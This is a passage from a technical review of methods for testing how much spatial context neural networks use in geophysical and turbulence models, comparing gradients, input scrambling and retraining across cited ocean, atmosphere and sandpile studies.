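The curve is cumulative, because scrambling large blocks also destroys all the smaller structure inside them. The difference F(2ℓ/L) − F(ℓ/L) is therefore the share of the network's advantage that comes from structure between ℓ and 2ℓ in size. Scrambling up to L/4 removed less than half of the advantage. Extending the scrambling from L/4 to L/2 removed a further 0.55 to 0.59, by far the largest step. This held for grids of side 32, 64 and 128, so the important scale grew with the grid.

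Orzechowski and colleagues caution that the result depends partly on the network's design. They used more layers for larger grids so that the stencil would stay a fixed fraction of the side. With the layers they describe, the stencil is 15, 31 and 63 sites wide on the three grids, just under half the side, and the network then combines the results from across the grid into one score. The test therefore shows which scales a network uses if its design allows it, and a network with a stencil of fixed width might have given a different curve.

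A second version of the test supports their reading without using the network. The contrast between the middle of the grid and its edges, calculated directly from the image, predicted extreme avalanches with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Scrambling in blocks of side L/4 lowered this to between 0.73 and 0.76, and blocks of side L/2 lowered it to chance. The edge strips are L/4 wide, so a block of side L/4 lies entirely in the middle or entirely at an edge, and the contrast survives. A block of side L/2 covers equal parts of both, so scrambling mixes them. The "scale" in this test is thus the block size that destroys a pattern, not the size of the pattern, which here extends across the whole grid.

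A conditional mean curve for a single site could not have shown this. A grid of side 128 has 16,384 sites, and one grain barely changes the contrast between the middle and the edges, so each site's curve would be almost flat. Scrambling changes thousands of sites at once, so its effect includes any interactions among them.

### Where each test goes wrong

The first weakness of gradients is that derivatives of opposite sign cancel when averaged, as they do in "product". Taking absolute values prevents this but discards the direction of the effect. Plotting a few individual maps beside the average shows both the size and the direction.

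A gradient can also be close to zero even though the network responds to the input. For example, a network that outputs tanh(5C), a smooth step from −1 to 1, is saturated at C = 1, where its derivative is only 0.0009. But if C falls from 1 to −1, the output falls from almost 1 to almost −1. Changing the input by a finite amount can therefore reveal an effect that the gradient misses.

Units that set negative sums to zero cause a more abrupt version of the problem. Luo, Li and colleagues note that if such a unit produces the output and is at zero, the whole Jacobian map is zero. The "extremes only" network, which responds only when C exceeds 3.15, has a zero derivative on more than 99.9% of samples. If someone averages the maps from 1,000 independent samples, there is a 44% chance that they are all blank. More samples from the extremes would fix this. But a blank map can also be correct. In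 some of the cases in *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series*, the gradient was zero everywhere because the model's average prediction did not depend on the context.

Scrambling makes large changes, so it doesn't have these problems, but it can create maps unlike anything in the training data. In the running example, the difference between neighbouring values has a variance of 0.4. If scrambling made neighbours independent, the variance would be 2, and the typical difference would be 2.2 times larger. On a smoother map, where neighbours have a correlation of 0.99, the typical difference would be ten times larger. A network that responds to gradients might then give extreme outputs, and the researcher could mistake the effect of unfamiliar inputs for a loss of useful information. This is less of a problem for sandpile images because every site is 0 or 1 before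 and after scrambling, although some local arrangements may become more common.

Scrambling requires another precaution when the network outputs a map. The sandpile network gives one score for the whole image, but an ocean network predicts a value at each point. Ordinary scrambling would move the input value at the point being predicted, so even a network that uses only that value would lose accuracy and appear to depend on spatial context. The researcher has to keep that value fixed and scramble only its surroundings, which means running the network separately for each output point, or together for points far enough apart not to interfere.

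Retraining on the scrambled images removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs. In *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026) shuffled the pixels within 9×9 patches of microscope images and trained new networks to tell blood vessels from background. Accuracy stayed surprisingly high, even when they also removed differences in brightness and contrast between patches. This shows what a network can learn from shuffled patches, but a network trained on intact patches may still depend on the arrangement of the pixels. Wunsch and colleagues raise the same objection to retraining in general, since each new network may have learned different features.

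## Retraining with fewer inputs or a smaller window

Perturbing a trained network measures what that network does, whereas retraining without an input measures how well a network can do the task when that input is missing. The results can differ greatly, because a new network can learn to use a correlated input instead.

### What retraining measures

We can calculate the difference in the running example. Let r be the correlation between C and N, and suppose that the target is aC + bN and the network outputs it exactly. Scrambling gives each sample a value N′ from another sample, so the error is b(N′ − N), with a mean square of 2b². If we retrain without N, the best network replaces N with its average given C, which is rC. The error is then b(N − rC), with a mean square of b²(1 − r²). So

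error after scrambling ÷ error after retraining = 2/(1 − r²)

The ratio is 5.6 for a correlation r of 0.8 and about 100 for 0.99. On a smooth map, a trained network may depend heavily on a neighbouring value even though a network retrained without it performs almost as well. With more inputs, r² becomes the share of the removed input's variance that the remaining inputs can predict.

Correlated inputs are not always replaceable, however. The next table gives R² for the best network without N, for three different targets.

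| Target | Derivative with respect to N | R² without N, correlation 0.8 | R² without N, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1 | 64% | 98% |
| (C + N)/2 | 0.5 | 90% | 99.5% |
| C − N | −1 | 10% | 0.5% |

The derivatives don't depend on the correlation, but as it rises, N becomes easier to replace in an average and harder to replace in a difference.

Removing inputs one at a time can also understate what a group of inputs contributes. For the target (C + N)/2, removing either input lowers R² by 10 percentage points, but removing both lowers it by 100. The gain from adding an input also depends on the order in which we add them. N raises R² by 90 points if we add it first and by 10 if we add it after C.

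Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026) draw the same distinction between retraining and SHAP in *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*. SHAP uses a network already trained on all the inputs and divides its predictions among those inputs.

Training rarely finds the best possible network, so some changes in accuracy come from the random starting weights or a change in the network's size. A network may also fail to benefit from an extra input because it did not learn to use it. An ablation result therefore applies to a particular design, data set and training procedure.

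### How wide a window ocean networks need

In 2024, Gultekin and colleagues used retraining to find out how much context a network needs to estimate the effect of unresolved ocean eddies. Their data came from CM2.6, a climate simulation with an ocean grid of about 0.1°, which they coarsened to 0.4°, 0.8°, 1.2° and 1.6°. The networks took maps of velocity and temperature and estimated the missing terms in the equations for both. Gultekin and colleagues compared the 21×21 window of earlier networks for this task with windows 15, 11, 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 points wide.

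A network with smaller filters normally has fewer weights, and that alone might make it less accurate. To prevent this, the experiment used eight layers in every network and more filters in the networks whose filters were smaller. The first layer has 128 filters of 5×5 points in the 21×21 network, and 279 filters of 2×2 points in the 7×7 network. Every version has roughly a quarter of a million weights.

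Accuracy levelled off at a 7×7 window at all four resolutions, for both momentum and temperature. The other 392 points of the original window added little or nothing to the accuracy a newly trained network could reach.

As the previous section noted, at least 90% of the gradient fell within 7×7 points, which supports the same conclusion. This is useful evidence at 0.4° and 0.8°, where the standard network's windows are 21×21 and 11×11 points. At 1.2° and 1.6°, the standard network's filters span only 7×7 points, so if the gradients there came from that network, the share would be 100% regardless of what it had learned.

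Even at 0.4°, the two tests could have given different results, as they did for the internal tides. Both gave about the same width, which makes it less likely that the 21×21 network responded to distant points it didn't need, or that many small derivatives further out added up to an important effect.

The network may use part of the 7×7 window to calculate derivatives. Adding the same velocity at every point leaves the missing force unchanged, so the network needs velocity differences between points. A one-point window can't provide them. If the inputs had been velocity gradients, accuracy might have levelled off at a smaller window.

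The width that sufficed was also seven grid points at every resolution, which covers 2.8° on the finest grid and 11.2° on the coarsest. The relevant distance therefore seems to grow with the grid spacing rather than simply match the size of an ocean eddy.

### When retraining and derivatives give different rankings

Bodner, Balwada and Zanna found a sharper conflict in 2023, when they applied both kinds of test to the network for vertical buoyancy fluxes. Their data came from twelve regions of LLC4320, a global ocean simulation on a 1/48° grid, chosen to include a mix of strong and weak variability. They averaged the fields over the depth of the mixed layer, and over 12 hours to remove most of the tides and fast waves. They then coarsened the data to five grid spacings from 1/12° to 1° and trained a separate network for each, using a random 80% of about 10,000 samples for training and the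 rest for testing.

The networks' R² was at least 0.2 higher than the existing formula's in every region and at every grid spacing. To find out which of the nine inputs made them accurate, the researchers removed one at a time and retrained. Removing strain, which is not in the formula, reduced R² the most at all five spacings. Removing any other input, including those the formula uses, made very little difference.

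The Jacobian gave a different ranking. For each input, the researchers averaged the derivative of the output at one grid cell with respect to that input at a single cell. Mixed layer depth ranked first, followed by boundary layer depth, the buoyancy gradient and vorticity. Strain had a noticeable derivative only at 1°.

They explain the conflict by how local each input's effect is. Mixed layer depth is a local property that depends mostly on the heat and wind at the surface above it, so its value at one point has a large effect. They describe the dependence on strain as non-local, meaning that the network responds to the large-scale pattern of strain and no single value matters much.

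A small example reproduces both rankings. Let M be the standardized mixed layer depth at the centre, and let S be the average strain over a 15×15 window. S has a variance of 0.64 and is independent of M. The network outputs 0.5M + S. Boundary layer depth, another input, has a correlation of 0.95 with M.

| Input | Largest derivative | R² after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed layer depth | 0.5 | 97% |
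| Strain | 0.004 | 28% |

Strain has small derivatives because its effect is spread over 225 points. Removing mixed layer depth worsens the network's predictions only slightly, because boundary layer depth can replace it.

Bodner and co-authors describe this second effect as an important limitation. Removing one of the four correlated surface inputs (mixed layer depth, boundary layer depth, heat flux and wind stress) may not reduce accuracy even if the network uses that input. Removing all four together would show whether the task needs information about surface conditions.

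This objection applies less to the result for strain, because the other eight inputs did not make up for its removal. A network could in principle reconstruct some of the strain from the maps of vorticity and divergence, but the retrained networks evidently did not reconstruct it well enough.

The evidence that the dependence on strain is non-local is weaker. The derivatives could be small because the dependence is spread over many points, or because positive and negative values cancelled in the averages. Cancellation would occur if the averages kept the signs and strain raised the flux in some places and lowered it in others. A direct test would be to retrain the network with strain only at the central point. If accuracy barely changed, the network would not need the surrounding strain values.

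Random starting weights alone can shift R² by up to 0.1, so a single ablation run can't reliably rank inputs whose removal lowers R² by less than that. The random split also put samples from the same places and seasons in both the training and test data. When the researchers held out a whole region instead, R² stayed about the same. R² dropped when they held out winter, and in the Kuroshio Current it fell below zero at every spacing finer than 1°. An ablation test on held-out winters might rank the inputs differently.

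### Two results of seven

Bodner and co-authors also found that 90% of the Jacobian lay within seven grid points of the centre at all five spacings. They describe this as complementing the seven-point stencil in the study by Gultekin and colleagues, but their seven is a radius and Gultekin's is a width. A 7×7 window extends only three points from its centre and contains 49 points. A circle with a radius of seven points is 15 points wide and contains 149 of the 361 points in the 19×19 stencil of Bodner's network.

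Gultekin and colleagues squared the derivatives before adding them up, which gives more weight to the large ones near the centre and may account for some of the gap. If the Jacobian map is bell-shaped and a circle of radius 7 holds 90% of the absolute gradient, a circle of radius 5 holds 90% of the squared gradient. That circle is still wider than a 7×7 window.

Bodner and colleagues suggest that a smaller network might be enough for use in climate models. The Jacobian makes this plausible but can't establish it, for the reasons given in the previous section. Repeating the experiment that Gultekin and colleagues ran, with a series of narrower windows and a fixed number of weights, would test it.

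### A similar conflict over the Gulf Stream

In March 2026, Ismaili and colleagues reported another case in which retraining and a test of the trained network gave conflicting results. Their network estimates how weather fronts and slanting air currents, which are too small for a 100 km grid to resolve, move heat, moisture and momentum up and down over the Gulf Stream region. They trained it on nearly 10 million samples from a 30-year simulation with a 14 km grid over the North Atlantic.

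The network takes 244 inputs, most of them vertical profiles at 22 levels. It uses horizontal derivatives of wind and temperature instead of the profiles of neighbouring columns, and these derivatives supply some of the same information.

Ismaili and colleagues first trained a network on only wind, temperature and surface pressure, then retrained with additional groups of inputs. The two wind derivatives that make up the horizontal divergence were particularly helpful for all four fluxes. Yet the horizontal derivatives had extremely small SHAP values in the full network. Ismaili and colleagues speculate that the divergence terms may be highly correlated with moisture and vertical velocity, and that the full network gives more weight to those.

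The order in which inputs were added may also explain why the retraining results and the SHAP values differ. In one series of experiments, the researchers added each group by itself to the basic inputs. In the other, they added the groups one after another, with divergence before moisture and vertical velocity. Neither series removed divergence from the complete set of inputs, which is the set used by the network that the SHAP values describe. Like N in the average of C and N, divergence could be very helpful when added early but nearly redundant when added last. Retraining the full network without the divergence terms would allow a fairer comparison with the SHAP values.

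Vertical velocity also had fairly small SHAP values on average, but redundancy can't fully explain this, because adding it last still improved skill by about 20%. Ismaili and colleagues found that vertical velocity mattered most in organized heavy precipitation, which makes up less than 1% of the samples but has the largest fluxes. Mean absolute SHAP values weight every sample equally, but R² depends on squared errors, so a few samples with very large fluxes can affect it strongly.

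### Neighbouring columns or a better local input

A network may need data from neighbouring locations only because its inputs lack a useful local quantity. Wang, Yuval and O'Gorman (2022; a different Wang from the lead author of the internal-tide study) investigated this for the atmosphere in *Non-local parameterization of atmospheric subgrid processes with neural networks*. Parameterizations of clouds and convection traditionally use a single column of air, on the assumption that these processes mainly move heat and water vertically. But storms can tilt and extend across several columns.

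The researchers simulated a planet covered by ocean on a 12 km grid and averaged the results to 192 km. They trained one network on a single column and another on the 3×3 block of columns centered on the same point. Both took temperature, water content and the two horizontal winds at 30 levels, which makes 120 inputs for one column and 1,080 for nine. Both predicted the same eight quantities in the central column, including a rate closely related to rainfall and the vertical transport of momentum by unresolved motions.

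The 3×3 network was more accurate for six of the eight quantities, no better for turbulent mixing, and worse for radiation. To check whether the extra weights caused the gains, Wang and colleagues also varied the number and size of the layers. A 3×3 network with one hidden layer of 64 units outperformed all the single-column networks they tried, including one with eight layers of 256 units, so the neighbouring columns supplied useful information.

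Widening the window to 5×5 or 7×7 columns gave no further improvement for almost all quantities. Distant columns may contain nothing useful for this task, but these networks, with 3,000 and 5,880 inputs, may also have been harder to train, since a perfectly trained network would never get worse from having more inputs.

The gain varied widely between samples. The 3×3 network was less accurate than the single-column one for 41% of samples when predicting the rain-related rate and for 46% when predicting the transport of north–south momentum, although most of these losses were tiny. Among midlatitude samples with heavy rain, the largest gains tended to occur where clouds formed narrow lines along fronts. Averaging over 192 km blurs these lines, and the surrounding columns may help the network detect them. A window that seems wide enough on average may be too narrow for particular kinds of weather,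 or for ocean fronts.

Wang and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out what information the network used from neighbouring columns. This method passes an output back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. They retrained the network to predict one quantity at a time to keep the scores for different quantities separate. For the rain-related rate, temperature and water were most relevant in the central column. The east–west wind was most relevant in the columns to the east and west, and the north–south wind in the columns to the north and south.

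These are the values needed to estimate horizontal divergence, which measures whether air is spreading out or flowing together. Air that flows together near the surface has to rise, so divergence is related to vertical velocity. The network might therefore have been using the neighbouring columns to estimate how fast air in the central column was rising.

Wang and colleagues tested this idea by retraining the single-column network with either divergence or vertical velocity as an extra input:

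- Divergence improved the single-column network, but not as much as the neighbouring columns did.
- Vertical velocity improved it more than the neighbouring columns did for most of the eight quantities.
- For the transport of momentum in both directions, the neighbouring columns remained better than vertical velocity.

They also gave a 3×3 network the vertical velocity of its central column and recalculated the relevance scores. For the rain-related rate, vertical velocity accounted for 45% of the total relevance, and the scores of the neighbouring winds fell sharply. For the transport of north–south momentum, it accounted for only 4.7%, and the neighbouring winds kept most of their relevance. The relevance scores and the retraining results both indicate that vertical velocity can largely replace the neighbours for rain but not for momentum.

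One difficulty with the result for rain is that the vertical velocity in the training data may contain information that a climate model can't provide. Conservation of mass makes a cell's average vertical velocity depend on the winds along its edges, but the coarse horizontal winds are averages over whole cells and only approximate those edge values. Wang and colleagues therefore did not consider divergence and vertical velocity equivalent inputs.

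Ismaili and colleagues later examined this difficulty by comparing vertical velocities averaged from the 14 km simulation with those from a similar simulation run on a 110 km grid. The strongest upward velocities were more than twice as large in the averaged data, whereas the temperatures had almost the same distribution in both. The researchers therefore advise against using vertical velocity as an input in a running climate model. The neighbours may still be useful in practice, even for quantities where vertical velocity replaced them in the 2022 tests.

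Ismaili and colleagues varied the window vertically and found that its effect again depended on the choice of inputs. One network predicted the flux at each level from the inputs at that level alone, another also used the levels immediately above and below, and a third used the whole profile. When the inputs included vertical velocity, most of the improvement came from adding the adjacent levels. The rest of the profile became more important when vertical velocity was left out, especially for heat and moisture.

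The number of weights varied in this comparison. The two more local networks had hidden layers one eighth as wide, to suit their fewer inputs and outputs, so some of the advantage of using the whole profile could come from the larger network. Gultekin and colleagues had ruled out an effect of network size in their own window experiment.

In a further test, Ismaili and colleagues replaced the two divergence terms with their sum in a network that also received inputs from the levels above and below. Its performance fell by 25% on average. The sum would have been enough if the network had needed only the divergence, so it is risky to name the quantity that a network extracts from its neighbours.

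### Is turbulence weakly non-local?

Turbulence researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about spatial context. Srinivasan, Chekroun and McWilliams (2023) concluded in *Turbulence Closure with Small, Local Neural Networks* that the effect of unresolved turbulence depends only weakly on distant points. In July 2026, McConkey and colleagues found that networks given a neighbourhood of points clearly outperformed networks given a single point.

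Srinivasan and colleagues simulated two-dimensional turbulence on a grid of 1,024×1,024 points and coarsened it to 64×64. Their networks had two layers of 5×5 filters and as few as 800 weights, whereas earlier networks for similar problems had eight or more layers and hundreds of thousands of weights. They found that simulations with these small networks stayed accurate and stable over long periods, and inferred that the missing stress must depend on a fairly small neighbourhood.

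They also calculated the correlation between vorticity and the missing term at different distances, and found it was weak beyond a region about seven points wide. In a second flow, with jets like those on Jupiter, the correlation extended further across the jets, but the same small network design still worked. The correlations are weaker evidence than the simulations because they are subject to the correlation-length trap and can miss effects that depend on combinations of points.

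McConkey and colleagues studied three-dimensional flow between two walls. They averaged the velocity over blocks of 4×4×4 points and trained networks to predict the missing stress from the velocity gradients. Some networks used the gradients at a single point, and others had four layers of 3×3×3 filters. They also compared networks with and without a built-in rule that rotating the flow must rotate the stress in the same way. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true stress for networks trained and tested in the same part of the flow.

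| Model | Gradients available | Near the wall | Mid-channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark formula (1979), no training | One point | 0.491 | 0.633 |
| Network without the rotation rule | One point | 0.533 | 0.655 |
| Network with the rotation rule | One point | 0.517 | 0.647 |
| Network without the rotation rule | Neighbourhood | 0.700 | 0.814 |
| Network with the rotation rule | Neighbourhood | 0.760 | 0.874 |

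The one-point networks hardly improved on a formula from 1979. They had about 21,000 weights, compared with 47,000 and 95,000 for the neighbourhood networks in the table. Size does not seem to explain their higher error, though, since neither kind of one-point network reached a low error at any size that McConkey and colleagues tried. The researchers trained each network only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance, but the gap in error between the one-point and neighbourhood networks is large and appears in all their tests.

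The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Two layers of 5×5 filters and four layers of 3×3×3 filters both have a window nine points wide. Srinivasan and colleagues call this width weakly non-local because they compare it with earlier networks, one of which had a 41×41 window on a 64×64 grid, while McConkey and colleagues call it non-local because they compare it with a single point. Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a 3×3 window as too small for their problem, which fits the poor results of the one-point networks.

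### The role of filter width

McConkey and colleagues note that predicting the stress becomes more local as the filter narrows, where the filter is the averaging that produces the coarse data. A one-dimensional calculation shows why. Suppose that the velocity in a coarse cell of width Δ is

u = a + bx + cx²/2

where x is the distance from the centre. The missing stress is the average of u² minus the square of the average of u, which works out as

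stress = b²Δ²/12 + c²Δ⁴/720

The first term has the same form as the Clark formula and can be calculated from b, the gradient at the centre. The second term depends on c, the rate at which the gradient changes across space, which a network has to estimate from other points. Halving Δ divides the first term by 4 and the second by 16, so in a narrow enough cell the gradient at one point determines nearly all of the stress.

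This doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, however. Srinivasan and colleagues coarsened their grid by a factor of 16 and McConkey and colleagues by a factor of 4. These factors are not comparable, because they measure the filter width relative to the original grid rather than to the eddies in the flow. If they were comparable, Srinivasan and colleagues' flow should have needed more context, but they called the dependence weak. One flow is also two-dimensional and the other three-dimensional, and small eddies depend on large ones differently in two and three dimensions.

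The ocean studies provide better evidence on filter width, because each used several widths with the same simulation. Gultekin and colleagues needed a window of seven grid points even as the grid spacing grew fourfold. In Bodner's networks, the radius that held 90% of the Jacobian stayed at about seven points while the spacing grew twelvefold. In both cases, the distance in kilometres increased roughly in proportion to the filter width.

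McConkey and colleagues tested only one filter width, so their data can't show whether a neighbourhood helps less when the filter is narrower. Researchers could test this by filtering one turbulent flow at several widths and training networks with windows of 1, 3, 5 and 9 points at each width. Keeping the number of weights fixed and training each network several times would separate the effect of context from those of network size and chance.
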